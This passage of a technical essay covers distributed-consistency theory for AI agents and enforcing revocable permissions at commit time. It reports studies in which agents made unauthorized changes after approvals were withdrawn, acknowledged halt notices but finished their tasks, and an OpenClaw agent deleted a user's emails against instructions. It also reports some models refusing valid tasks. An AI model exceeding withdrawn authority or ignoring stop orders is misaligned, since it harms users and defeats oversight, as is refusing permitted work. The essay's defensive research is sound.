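Under the CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity"), a problem has a consistent, coordination-free distributed implementation if and only if it is monotonic (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2020, *Keeping CALM*). A problem P is monotonic if S ⊆ T implies P(S) ⊆ P(T) for all inputs S and T, which means that further information can add to the answer but never withdraw part of it. Consistency here means that the program's results do not depend on the order in which messages arrive. It does not require reads to be recent.

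Hellerstein and Alvaro compare detecting deadlocks with finding garbage in computer memory. A deadlock is a circle of programs that are all waiting for each other. Once a machine has found such a circle, it can report the deadlock without consulting other machines, because no further information from them can overturn the finding. A piece of memory is garbage if nothing refers to it any longer. A machine that knows of no references to it still has to check with the other machines, because one of them may have a reference.

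An agent that checks its constraints faces both kinds of question. If the constraints form a grow-only set and the agent's local replica holds one that forbids an action, no later message can change the answer, so the agent can safely refuse at once. But if the replica holds no such constraint, one may still be on its way, so the agent cannot safely conclude from local data that nothing forbids the action.

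Revocable permissions have the same difficulty, because the valid ones are the grants minus the revocations. Laddad, Cheung and colleagues (2022), in *Keep CALM and CRDT On*, illustrate this with a shopper who puts a potato and a Ferrari in an online basket, removes the Ferrari and checks out. If the checkout reaches a replica before the removal does, the shopper buys the Ferrari. The replicas would eventually agree on the correct basket, but the sale has already gone through. Laddad and colleagues propose that a store answer monotonic queries locally and coordinate for the others.

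Sometimes a sender can provide the missing information. In a 2019 version of *Keeping CALM*, Hellerstein and Alvaro describe a checkout message that lists all the shopper's earlier changes, so that a replica can wait until it has them. A user's request to an agent could likewise list the constraints the user had already written. This works much like the dependency lists in COPS and has the same gap, since the list omits a revocation by somebody else.

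*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the theorem to problems with several acceptable answers, such as electing a leader. According to the paper, a system has to coordinate when it makes a commitment, which is a decision that rules out a possibility not included in any that remain. In Hellerstein's example, three voters each cast a ballot they cannot change. Once two ballots name the same candidate, a machine can announce the winner without waiting for the third. By the same reasoning, an agent that needs approval from two of three reviewers can act as soon as it has two, as long as reviewers cannot withdraw their approval.

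### A test for safety rules

CALM is a test for the conclusions that an agent draws from state. Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) give a test for the state itself, called invariant confluence, in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*. An invariant is a rule that the data must always satisfy. A set of operations is invariant-confluent if, whenever two replicas start from a common state and use these operations to reach valid states Dᵢ and Dⱼ, the merged state Dᵢ ⊔ Dⱼ is also valid. Bailis and colleagues prove that replicas can maintain an invariant without coordination, while staying available and converging, if and only if the operations pass this test.

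To use it, a developer writes down the safety rule, lists the operations that can affect it, and looks for two valid copies whose merge would break the rule. The rows below adapt cases that Bailis and colleagues analysed.

| Safety rule | What replicas do separately | Can a merge break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Every approval refers to a recorded request | Add requests and approvals | No |
| Every approval refers to a recorded request | Delete requests | Yes, if one replica deletes a request while another approves it, unless deleting a request also deletes its approvals |
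| At least one human reviewer remains | Remove reviewers | Yes, if two replicas each remove a different one of the last two |
| No two migrations share a number | Choose the next free number | Yes, as with migration 267, unless each agent has its own range of numbers |
| Total spending is at most $100 | Record payments | Yes, unless each replica has a fixed share |

Whether coordination is needed depends on both the rule and the operation, so labeling a whole record "safe to merge" is too crude. The table also shows that a small design change can sometimes remove the need to coordinate.

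Bailis and colleagues applied the test to TPC-C, a standard database benchmark modelled on a wholesale supplier. Ten of its twelve rules needed no coordination, and the other two concerned consecutive order numbers. Coordination can therefore be the exception in a realistic business application, but agents may have a different mix of rules. For a broader estimate, *When Coordination Is Avoidable* (2026) used a language model to classify 13,417 tasks from human occupations and found 42 per cent of them monotonic. That figure describes kinds of work, so we can infer little from it about permissions or budgets.

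The test protects only the rules that someone has written down. This is a serious limitation for agents, as the faulty canary on the Kubernetes cluster showed, and it is an argument for a single order. Bailis and colleagues recommend serializable transactions when developers cannot state their rules completely and correctly.

RedBlue consistency applies the same idea to individual operations. In *Making Geo-Replicated Systems Fast as Possible, Consistent when Necessary*, Li, Porto and colleagues label each operation blue or red. Blue operations run at the local replica and reach the others later, while red operations run in the same order at every replica. An operation can be blue if its order relative to other operations doesn't change the result and it cannot break an invariant. On an agent platform, adding a constraint or topping up a budget could be blue, while spending from an undivided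 budget or removing a reviewer would be red.

Revocations are harder to classify as red or blue. A blue revocation takes effect immediately on the user's own replica, but it has no fixed order relative to an agent's use of the permission elsewhere. If both the revocation and the use are red, the store orders them, but a user who has lost contact with the other replicas cannot revoke anything. A platform could apply the revocation locally at once and also send it for ordering, so that agents using that replica stop while the revocation reaches the others.

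### Hellerstein's argument about agent state

Joseph Hellerstein, a computer scientist at Berkeley who also works for Amazon Web Services, applied this reasoning to agents in *AI and the Mixed-Consistency Future* (2026). Many developers store an agent's memory in plain text files rather than in a database. Hellerstein agrees that this works well for reading, because language models can usually extract what they need from untidy text, but it fails for concurrent writing. A model has no comparable way to guess what the data would have been if two writes had arrived in the other order, and the two results can be arbitrarily different. Git, the version-control system that often holds such files, detects conflicts only after they have happened.

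Hellerstein concludes that agent state needs a mixture of guarantees. Logs that only gain entries and sets that only grow need no coordination, and last-writer-wins registers are good enough for unimportant metadata. Stronger guarantees are needed when two agents restructure the same software, or when a summary has to reflect a sequence of decisions. The article reports no experiments, and Hellerstein says that researchers still have to work out which state needs which guarantee.

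It also raises the question of whether consistency has to be all or nothing. If researchers could measure how far apart the possible results are, they could design systems with small, bounded errors. Hellerstein calls this idea "a bit notional". The approach seems more promising for summaries and plans than for permissions, where a single wrong answer can let an agent delete a folder.

AWS's *Consistency is the new latency* also recommends different guarantees for different data, but it puts all user permissions, security policies and system instructions under strong consistency. This is simpler, and it protects reads, which merging does not. Under Hellerstein's approach, developers would also look at the operation, so a store might accept a new restriction locally but coordinate before lifting one.

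### CodeCRDT and AgentRoom

Pugachev (2025), in *CodeCRDT*, tested several agents writing into one mergeable document. An "outliner" agent first creates the skeleton of a program, with gaps marked as to-do items. Up to five other agents then fill the gaps at the same time. The code is stored as a text CRDT, so simultaneous edits all survive. The agents coordinate only by watching the shared document.

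To avoid filling the same gap twice, an agent claims it in four steps:

1. It looks for a to-do item that has no owner.
2. It writes its own name in the item's owner field, a last-writer-wins register.
3. It waits 50 milliseconds for the replicas to exchange updates.
4. It reads the field again and starts work if its own name is still there.

Pugachev proves that at most one agent wins each item, but the proof assumes that the replicas have converged by step 4. Updates reportedly took 50 milliseconds to spread at the median and 200 at the 95th percentile. If the replicas have not converged by step 4, two agents can both find their own names and start the same job. CALM explains why a fixed wait cannot rule this out, since a late message can overturn the conclusion that nobody else has claimed the item.

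The experiment had 600 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did six small web-programming tasks 50 times each in parallel and 50 times each in sequence. Working in parallel made the agents 21.1 per cent faster on a tic-tac-toe game but 39.4 per cent slower on an algorithm visualiser, and 13.1 per cent slower on average. On the three tasks where they were slower, the parallel agents wrote between 82 and 189 per cent more code, which may explain much of the delay.

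All replicas converged in every run, and no text merge failed. But the merged programs could still contain errors such as duplicate declarations and mismatched types. Pugachev inspected 60 runs and estimated that 5 to 10 per cent had such conflicts. This estimate is shaky because the same passage gives rates of 20 per cent for simple tasks and 80 per cent for complex ones. The experiment also compared parallel work only with sequential work, so it cannot show whether a CRDT is better than a lock or a central server.

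*AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) adds explicit coordination to a mergeable workspace. Before writing a file, an agent requests it from a server, which denies the request if another agent holds the file. The text still merges, so edits by an agent that ignores the rule are not lost. Pairs of agents built a financial ledger, and a language model scored the results from 0 to 1. The average was 0.669 with the full system and 0.575 with the mergeable workspace alone. A single agent scored 0.544, and two agents whose separate files were combined afterwards scored 0.456.

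The order of these scores fits the case for mixed consistency, in which text can be merged but agents must agree on who owns a file. But the evidence for the effect of the coordination tools is weak. A comparison meant to isolate that effect had only seven runs in one condition, and Cho and Lee could not rule out that the tools made no difference.

### Replicas that agree on a contradiction

The main objection to mergeable state is that replicas can agree on contradictory text. If one user writes "never delete emails" and another writes "delete newsletters after a month", a grow-only set gives every agent both instructions. The model then has to choose between them, and two agents with identical state may choose differently. *S-Bus* (2026) gives the example of "schema uses PostgreSQL" and "schema uses DynamoDB", which no merge can preserve together because a project has to use one database.

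A single order does not remove the contradiction either, but it can let a writer catch it earlier. If the store rejects the second write because the record has changed, the writer sees the first rule and can reconcile the two before any agent acts on them. With a merge, both writers may have moved on to other work by the time anyone notices the contradiction. S-Bus therefore relies on its version check for such writes and treats CRDTs as suitable for data that only accumulates.

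One reply is to expose the contradiction and let the agent abstain. *StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) describes a memory that keeps all claims and marks those that cannot be true together. A developer declares which properties can have only one value, such as a project's deadline. If two branches of an agent's work record different deadlines, the memory returns both as a conflict, and a fixed procedure picks one or abstains.

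In a simulated task, agents whose memory had overwritten one of two conflicting claims acted confidently on a wrong value in 40 per cent of cases. Agents whose memory kept both claims and that abstained when unsure never made this error after using the available checks. StateFuse did no better than a plain multi-value memory with the same caution, so the benefit came from preserving the conflict and abstaining. However, caution also reduced accuracy from 97.5 to 64.9 per cent on 282 questions from a public benchmark.

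The store could also hold each constraint as typed fields instead of a sentence: an action, the data it applies to, and one of three values (allow, ask or forbid). If the join picks the strictest value, "allow" and "ask" merge to "ask" on every replica without a model's judgment. Spending limits can merge to the smaller number, so the conflict between $50 and $500 resolves to $50. But this works only for rules that fit the format, and "Be tactful with long-standing clients" does not.

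An explicit priority order helps when the stricter rule should not automatically win. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a memory in which trusted software, rather than the agent, attaches an authority score to each entry. An agent cannot raise its own score, and the conflict resolver uses no language model. A platform could use such scores to rank the operator's rules above the user's, and the user's above an agent's notes.

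Priority cannot settle every conflict. The software first has to recognise that two rules conflict, which is difficult if both are free text. Two rules from the same user have the same authority, and the narrower one may be an intended exception or a mistake. The agent should then ask the user, and can follow the stricter rule until it gets an answer. These measures leave fewer choices to the model, but they do not eliminate them when constraints are written in ordinary language.

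### Retiring a constraint

Constraints sometimes have to end. A user who wrote "don't contact the supplier" during a dispute will want to lift the ban afterwards, but a ban stored in a grow-only set cannot be removed. Similarly, nobody can raise a spending limit that always merges to the smaller number, or clear a one-way stop flag when work should resume.

The usual solution is a second grow-only set of removal records, called tombstones. A constraint applies if it is in the first set and not in the second. In the simplest version, a removed constraint can never return, because its tombstone is permanent. Giving each entry a unique tag avoids this, because a user who restores the constraint creates a new entry that the old tombstone does not cover.

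With tags, if the user wrote the same ban on a laptop and a phone, removing one copy leaves the other in force. StateFuse therefore lets a correction target either one entry or every entry with the same meaning. Removal by meaning is convenient for facts but risky for constraints because, as Volkov and colleagues define it, it also suppresses matching entries that arrive later. If a user restores the ban in the same words, it might have no effect. For constraints, a removal should cover only the entries that the person had seen.

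Tombstones also accumulate, and replicas cannot safely discard them on their own. Suppose every online replica has deleted the record of a revoked permission together with its tombstone. A laptop that has been offline for a month then reconnects, still holding the original grant. The other replicas have no record of the revocation, so they accept the grant as new and restore the permission. Hellerstein and Alvaro recommend coordinating these deletions in the background so that users do not have to wait. The replicas must first confirm that every copy has received the removal, and a device that never reconnects can block the deletion until an administrator excludes it.

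Retiring a constraint is therefore worth coordinating, even though mergeable types avoid coordination elsewhere. It happens rarely and gives the agent more freedom, so a platform has reason to confirm that the person is authorized to lift the constraint and has seen its current version. If coordination is slow or fails, the agent keeps obeying a constraint it no longer needs.

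## The case for checking authority when an action takes effect

An agent can work from an out-of-date rule without breaking the current one, provided the service that performs its actions checks the current rule. Suppose an agent read an hour ago that it may delete old files, and the user has since withdrawn the permission. The agent still plans as if it had permission, but if the file service checks the permission at the moment of deletion, it will refuse the request, and only the agent's time will be wasted.

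This design lets replicas, caches, memories and summaries lag, as long as the service that makes a change checks current authority when it makes it. The check protects against an agent's mistake whether it came from a slow replica, a crash, an inaccurate summary or a model that failed to follow its instructions. The idea dates back to at least 1975, when Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued that a secure system should check every access to every protected object, a principle they called complete mediation.

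An authority check tests only whether the action is allowed now, whereas Khan's L1 validates the agent's reads at commit. A change that doesn't affect whether the action is allowed therefore cannot block the agent, and there is no need to record what the agent read.

### The five parts of a justification

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, develops this idea in detail as commit-time authorization. The original July 2026 version has four checks, and a November revision has five. An agent that proposes an action must present a justification, a bundle of signed claims that each come from the service that owns the relevant fact. In the examples below, an agent proposes to delete a folder.

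| Part | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Someone with authority has allowed the action and has not withdrawn permission | The manager's approval is in force |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The folder is still at version 7, which the manager saw |
| Dependencies | Every step that had to come first has finished | The backup is complete |
| Binding | The approval covers exactly this action | It names this folder, and deletion rather than archiving |
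| Eligibility | The run that proposes the action is still live | The user has not cancelled the run |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding. The developer decides which of the other parts an action needs.

Write σ for the current state of the services, c for the exact action and J for a justification. J is valid for c in σ if it meets all of these conditions:

- J contains a claim for every part that the policy requires.
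- Each claim has a genuine signature from the service that the policy trusts for that part.
- All the claims carry the identifier of the same justification.
- Every claim is still true in σ.
- The binding names c, including its target and content.

The agent may present a set C of justifications, and the action is authorized if at least one of them is valid: ∃J ∈ C such that Valid((σ, c), J). For example, if two managers approve a deletion and one later withdraws approval, the agent can still go ahead as long as the other approval stands.

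### Two approvals that add up to none

Without the rule about identifiers, a service can act on an approval that nobody gave. In Santos-Grueiro's example, approval 3 allows a change to a ticket at version 7. Someone then edits the ticket, which becomes version 8. Approval 4 allows the change at version 8, but its approver withdraws it.

| | Grant | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | In force | Out of date (version 7) |
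| Approval 4 | Withdrawn | Current (version 8) |

Neither approval justifies the change. But a service that checks the grant and the premise separately finds a live grant from approval 3 and a current premise from approval 4, so it makes the change. Suppose the edit raised a refund from $50 to $5,000. The person who gave approval 3 never agreed to the larger refund, and the person who gave approval 4 has said no to it.

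Signatures cannot expose a mixture of claims from different justifications, because each claim is genuine. The service has to check that all the claims belong to the same justification. When Santos-Grueiro presented such a mixture to an approval system built on LangChain, the system rejected it, but the change went through once the identifier check was removed. The case is artificial, and Santos-Grueiro found no example of it in a released product.

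### Why the check and the action must be one step

Even a complete check can be out of date by the time the service acts on it. If a service confirms an approval and deletes the folder 50 milliseconds later, the manager can withdraw the approval in between. The service can prevent this by checking and acting in one atomic step, such as a single database transaction. The withdrawal then takes effect either before the step, in which case the service refuses to delete the folder, or after it, in which case the approval was valid when the service used it.

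Santos-Grueiro tested this on three small services that managed browser accounts, tickets and branches of work. Each service received four actions that it should allow and four that it should refuse. Without protection, the services performed all 12 forbidden actions. When they checked just before acting that the target was unchanged, they still performed nine, including all three in which authority changed after the check. When they checked the whole justification under the same lock as the action, they performed none of the forbidden actions and all 12 permitted ones.

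Human approval alone does not ensure that a write is still valid when it takes effect. LangChain's approval feature shows the ticket's state as of the model's write request, waits for a person to approve, then performs the write without rechecking the ticket. In 23 runs where the ticket's owners changed something relevant while an approval was pending, LangChain carried out all 28 affected writes. A more careful model could not have prevented this, because the model is not called between the change and the write.

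Sometimes an agent invalidates its own approval. All five models in the study sent two writes in one message, both approved for version 7 of a ticket. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, so the approval for the second was no longer valid. LangChain performed both writes, while the protected service rejected the second every time.

### When the approval lives in another service

A single transaction is not available when one service stores the approvals and another stores the tickets. The ticket service can check that an approval still stands, but someone may withdraw the approval before the service changes the ticket. The HTTP `If-Match` header can make the write conditional on the ticket's version, but withdrawing an approval does not change that version.

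Santos-Grueiro's solution is a single-use reservation:

1. The approval service checks the justification.
2. It issues a signed reservation that names the exact action, the ticket's version, an expiry time and a number it has never used before.
3. In one transaction, the ticket service checks the reservation and the ticket's version, records the number as used, and makes the change.

The reservation gives the ticket service a small amount of authority, so it can act without checking with the approval service again. But withdrawing the approval does not cancel a reservation already issued. In one scripted test, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock, valid through tick 12. The approver withdrew the approval at tick 11, but the ticket service still accepted the reservation at tick 12. It would have refused the reservation at tick 13 or on a second use.

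The delay is limited because the ticket service can use the reservation at most τ + 2ε after issue, where τ is the reservation's lifetime and ε is the largest error of either service's clock. If the approval service's clock runs ahead by ε, it stamps an expiry time that is ε too late. If the ticket service's clock runs behind by ε, it accepts the reservation for another ε after that. With a lifetime of 10 seconds and clocks accurate to 5 milliseconds, the limit is 10.01 seconds. The acceptable delay depends on the permission, as a later section explains.

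The same limit applies to dependencies and eligibility, because the approval service checks them only when it issues a reservation. If the user cancels the run a moment later, the reservation stays valid. A revocation can take effect at once only if the platform can cancel reservations or both services commit together.

In 300 runs with separate services, `If-Match` allowed every write whose approval had been withdrawn. Two designs that rechecked the approval before writing blocked the write if the withdrawal came before the recheck, but not if it came after. The reservation system blocked the write in both cases, and every design allowed the valid writes. However, every withdrawal in these runs came before the approval service had issued a reservation. Only the scripted clock test covers a withdrawal during a reservation's lifetime.

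### What models do when authority changes

The check would be a rarely used backup if a capable model could be relied on to notice a withdrawn approval and stop. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 18 tasks in which an agent reads a record, prepares a change and writes it to a local service. The agent's instructions allow the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still hold. During the task, the record's owner withdraws the approval or changes another relevant fact.

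The study compared three conditions. In the silent condition, the agent received no signal. In the notice condition, it received a factual notice with the result of the preparation step. In the status condition, it had a tool for looking up the current authority but was not told to use it. Each model made 36 runs per condition without a check at the service. The table counts the runs in which the agent completed the task through an unauthorized change.

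| Model | Silent | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which it used the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |

Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because Anthropic's API refused many of its requests as possible cyber misuse, so its answered runs are a selected group.

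The test's design partly accounts for the silent result. In 22 of the 36 runs, no tool could have revealed the change in authority, so any agent that finished the task did so without authority. In the other 14, the agent could have found out by reading the record again or waiting for a step to finish. GPT-5.6 Sol still made the unauthorized change in eight of these runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in nine.

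Notices worked well for the stronger models. In 12 of its 15 failures with notices, Qwen sent the write together with the preparation request, before a notice could arrive. The status tool helped only the models that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the authority in 34 runs and almost stopped making unauthorized changes, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 12 and improved much less. Telling a model about a revocation is therefore useful, but some revocations will come after the last thing the model reads before acting.

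When the service checked authority as it wrote, no unauthorized change went through, but this was guaranteed because the test and the service applied the same rule. The agents' behavior after a refusal is more informative. In 42 of each model's 108 protected runs with a change, the agent could still complete the task legitimately, for example by asking for the new version of a record. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 30, Claude Fable 5 in 29, Gemma in 27, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16 and Qwen in 9. All 13 of Fable's failures were refusals by the API.

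Relying on a model's caution can also block valid work. In a separate test, each model received a task record, which carried a flag if the task's authority had lapsed, and had to commit or abort without checking further. Qwen committed 207 of 215 flagged tasks. Gemma and Claude Sonnet 5.5 committed none, GPT-5.6 Sol four, and Claude Fable 5 eight of the 128 it answered. But Gemma committed only 25 of 54 valid tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 22, and GPT-5.6 Sol none. GPT-5.6 Sol requested a fresh check that the test did not allow, so its result overstates how often it would abandon valid tasks in practice. In the main study, where agents could check again, the protected service refused none of the valid writes.

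Tests of stop orders gave similar results, though many of the models are older. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, placed a halt notice in a tool's output while an agent was working. Across six models, 28 of 120 agents stopped. When the harness ended the run upon detecting the notice, all 120 stopped, again because the design guaranteed it. In another test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini received the halt as a message in the conversation. In all 20 runs, they acknowledged it but finished the task anyway.

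Outdated state causes many of these failures. *CoSec* (2026) classified 795 security failures that occurred just after an agent's permissions changed. In 29.9 per cent, the agent continued with memories, jobs or transactions from before the change, and in 19.4 per cent it kept using a permission that had been restricted.

### Publishing code after a revocation

Santos-Grueiro tested agents on a longer coding task, in which they used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, to fix two historical bugs in Requests, a Python library. The agents edited, tested and committed the code, then asked a release service to publish it. The service kept the repository outside the agents' sandbox and held separate permissions for production, which users see, and staging, a trial environment. The release instructions told agents to publish to staging if they lost permission for production.

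Each model did both tasks twice under each of four conditions, for 80 runs in total. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved almost identically, so the table combines their runs.

| Condition | What happened in 12 runs |
|---|---|
| Permission unchanged, authority checked | 12 authorized production releases |
| Silent revocation, authority checked | 11 staging releases, 1 stopped without publishing |
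| Visible revocation, authority checked | 12 staging releases |
| Silent revocation, only the repository's version checked | 12 unauthorized production releases |

None of these agents looked up its permission before first trying to publish. The refusal did not waste their work, because staging was an approved alternative. Qwen and Gemma published in only two of their 32 runs. In the other 30, they usually ran out of steps or made errors, so their results show little about revocation.

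The code in the 12 unauthorized releases passed every test. Success on the task therefore doesn't show that the agent still had permission, and standard benchmarks can miss the problem. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench and withdrew it just before the first change. Gemma, GPT-5.6 Sol and both Claude models made the change in all 12 unprotected runs, and the official scorer gave them full credit.

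### Seventeen security advisories

Released products have had faults of this kind. Santos-Grueiro reviewed published advisories for three agent products and found 17 in which an approval did not cover the action that the product performed. In 12 of them, nothing had changed between the approval and the action, but the product did something that the approval had not named, displayed or recorded. In the other five, the approval remained in force after a change that should have ended it.

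Santos-Grueiro classifies 13 of the 17 faults as problems with binding, three as problems with a premise and one as a problem with the grant. Comparing the approval with the exact action would therefore have prevented most of them, whereas a fresher copy of the approval would not. The vendors have fixed all 17. Thirteen of the 17 come from one product, so the review can't be used to estimate how common such faults are across the industry.

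### What the proofs cover

The main claims have proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The central theorem applies when every protected action passes through the service and the service chooses a justification and acts in one indivisible step. Under these conditions, every action in the service's log had a valid justification when it took effect, even if grants, versions and runs changed between actions. By another theorem, a reservation can be used only once, only for the exact action it names, and no later than τ + 2ε after issue.

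Santos-Grueiro also proved 20 counterexamples, which show where a check or an assumption is needed. An unauthorized action can take effect if a service acts on the result of an earlier check, if a write bypasses the service, or if the policy omits a relevant fact. The result about mixed approvals also assumes that the services issuing claims are honest and never reuse an identifier. The two prototypes with separate services do not fully meet those assumptions, so they have only the reservation guarantee.

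The proofs concern a model of the system. They do not show that the Python services implement the model correctly, that the cryptography is sound, or that the system recovers properly from a crash.

### Actions that take another route

The check protects only actions that pass through it. Many agent platforms inspect each tool call in the harness, but one call can start a chain of other programs. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a script containing `git commit` and runs it later. A filter on tool calls detects only a request to run a script. ActPlane therefore enforces rules in the operating system's kernel, where it can detect the Git program starting. A rule that matches the command `git` still misses a Git client with another name.

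The service that owns a resource is well placed to check authority, because a repository server, for example, sees a request to publish no matter which program sends it. The platform must still make sure that the agent can't bypass the check. Removing a tool from the agent's list is not enough if the agent can still call it. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a design that keeps the service's credential behind the checkpoint, where the agent can't reach it.

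Outside companies' services are harder to protect. An email provider will not check a platform's approval records as part of its own transaction. The platform can put a gateway in front of the provider that checks the approval and then sends the email, but a revocation that arrives between the check and the sending comes too late. The provider's reply can also get lost, as in Zhu and Wang's budget example. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) applies a similar rule to an agent's actions in general, and allows a retry only after proof that the earlier attempt had no effect and can no longer have one.

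### Facts missing from the policy

A service cannot check a fact that its policy does not mention. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) tested a similar check. When authority changed between an agent's proposal and the action, the check stopped all 4,403 invalid actions and allowed all 5,899 valid ones. Shu then ran it on 2,560 attacks from a suite written for another system, CONTINUITY, which had stopped them all. With Shu's check, 25 per cent of the attacks led to an invalid action, mostly because they involved facts it did not cover, such as where a piece of data had come from.

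Shu also rebuilt an earlier monitor by Santos-Grueiro, and the rebuilt version let through 44.5 per cent of the attacks. Santos-Grueiro replies that this version used a different policy and a different service from the original. The reply supports the general point that protection depends as much on the list of facts as on the mechanism that checks them.

Checking more conditions can block valid actions. Shu's first version required an internal identifier to stay the same, so it refused valid actions whenever the system regenerated an equivalent authorization. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, claims tied to a service-wide counter caused refusals in all nine harmless cases because any unrelated change altered the counter, while claims tied to facts specific to the action allowed all nine.

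Someone has to translate the user's wishes into this list. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that a translation is correct if the original wording and the formal policy agree on every decision in every state the system can reach. Nobody can check that directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous. The policy also covers only what somebody thought to write down, as do the invariants in the case for mergeable state.

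### Rules that no service can check

Some instructions have no test that a service could run. For example, "Be tactful with long-standing clients" concerns the wording of an email, and no database records whether a sentence is tactful. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) distinguishes properties that a program can verify, such as a file's format, from those that need a language model as judge, such as tone.

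*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) examines which rules a gate can enforce if it can block actions but cannot undo them. Such a gate can enforce a rule if every violation happens at a definite step and the gate can keep track of what it needs to recognise that step. Examples include a daily spending cap and "send nothing after access is revoked". "Never email personal data to outsiders" also fits this form, but the gate needs a fallible judge to decide what counts as personal data. The gate cannot enforce "send a confirmation after every payment", because the payment itself does not break the rule and the gate cannot make the agent send the confirmation afterwards.

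Estimates of how many real rules a fixed check could cover vary widely because they measure different things. Zheng and colleagues examined 1,361 rules from the instruction files of 64 software projects and classed only 17 per cent as purely about reasoning, communication or style. The other 83 per cent concerned something a computer system can observe, but nearly three quarters of those needed knowledge of the project or the task. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" does not specify which command runs the tests.

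In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) examined 481 public instruction files for Claude Code and found that only about 4 to 16 per cent of the security rules identified in them matched a built-in control. "Never run npm publish" has a matching control because the platform can block that command, but "Never put customer secrets in logs" has none. The file doesn't show the developer which rules have a control, so a rule that looks enforced may depend entirely on the model reading and following it.

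Models are also unreliable at identifying which rules a fixed procedure can settle. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) asked several models to do this and kept only the rules on which they all agreed. Among an agent's own rules, 17 per cent of those the models said a fixed procedure could settle could not be settled that way.

A platform can combine a fixed check with a model's judgment. In *Sapien* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise a file and email the summary to Alice. A fixed policy allows the agent to read that file and send one email to Alice's address. A model then checks whether the summary is faithful to the file. If someone tricks the model into approving a bad summary, Alice may receive it, but the agent still cannot email anyone else. The same arrangement would work for an instruction like "be tactful", as long as the user accepts that the model will sometimes be wrong.

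### What the store and the context still have to protect

The check moves the need for strong consistency to the records the enforcing service consults. If the file service looks up permissions on a replica that lags by a minute, it can approve a deletion up to a minute after the permission was revoked. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the component that looks up current facts wrongly reported that everything was in order, and every preliminary check passed. Grants and revocations therefore need a linearizable record, and the service must either read it in the same step as the action or hold a reservation obtained from it.

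The service must also check a shared budget when a payment takes effect, and it must record the payment in the same step to avoid a lost update. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a decision based on the money already spent has to stay valid until the payment commits.

The store also has to deliver the user's decision to the service that enforces it. A "stop" doesn't revoke anything while it is still waiting in a message queue. If the service loses contact with the owner of the approvals, it has to fail closed or rely on an unexpired reservation.

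Memory and the context window still guide the agent's choices, and current systems guide them poorly after a revocation. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, loaded five agent-memory systems with a revoked policy and its replacement. By default, none of the systems enforced the revocation. The old policy ranked above the new one in searches and led agents to unsafe actions. A check at the service would stop any of those actions that passed through it, but the agent would still be planning from the revoked policy.

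The agent would also base what it says on the wrong policy. An agent that remembers an old refund rule can promise a customer $200, and the payment service can then correctly refuse to pay, leaving the customer with a written promise that no service checked. Promises, advice, tone and questions to the user all depend on what is in the model's context when it writes.

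## The case that constraints are lost in the context window, not the store

A model can follow only the rules it receives. A store may copy "ask before deleting" to every replica in the right order and without delay, but if the harness leaves that sentence out of the next call, the agent will act as if the rule didn't exist. On this view, strengthening only the store doesn't protect the copy that matters, which is the one in the context window.

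OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, keeps long-term memory in a file called `MEMORY.md` and loads it at the start of a session. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, a file that grows too large stays intact on disk, but the model receives a shortened copy. A linearizable read of the file would return every rule in it, but the model would still miss any rules in the part that OpenClaw cut.

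Compaction causes the same kind of loss in the middle of a conversation. When the context window is nearly full, the harness has a model summarise the conversation and continues from the summary. The prompt for the summary usually focuses on the work. Anthropic's standard prompt, for example, calls for anything that would help the model continue, such as the current state and the next steps. The summary can therefore omit an instruction to ask first, and an agent cleaning an inbox can carry on without knowing about it.

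### Session guarantees inside the context window

The session guarantees describe what a client sees of a store, but they can also be applied to what a model sees of its own conversation. Let K(c) be the set of earlier messages whose content the model can still recover from its context window during call c. K then plays the role of D(r), the set of writes a replica has applied when it serves a read. As long as the harness only appends text, K never shrinks. Compaction changes that:

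1. The user writes "ask before deleting" and then "clean up my inbox". The agent replies "I'll show you a list first". All three messages are in K.
2. The harness replaces them with the summary "The user wants the inbox cleaned up. 200 emails reviewed so far."
3. On the next call, K contains the request but neither the restriction nor the agent's reply.

The agent wrote the reply that disappeared, so the loss breaks read-your-writes. The restriction was visible on one call and gone on the next, which breaks monotonic reads. The user's second message is visible without the first, so the summary has also broken monotonic writes and re-created the first inbox failure. The store has broken none of these guarantees, since its log still holds all three messages.

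After compaction drops a rule, every later call can miss it, because the harness makes each new summary from the previous one. Under eventual consistency, a slow replica causes only finitely many later reads in a session to miss a write.

### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, let the OpenClaw agent work on a real email inbox. Willison (2026), a technology blog, reproduces Yue's posts and describes the accompanying screenshot. Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails. One command was meant to trash everything in the inbox from before 15 February that was not on the agent's own keep list.

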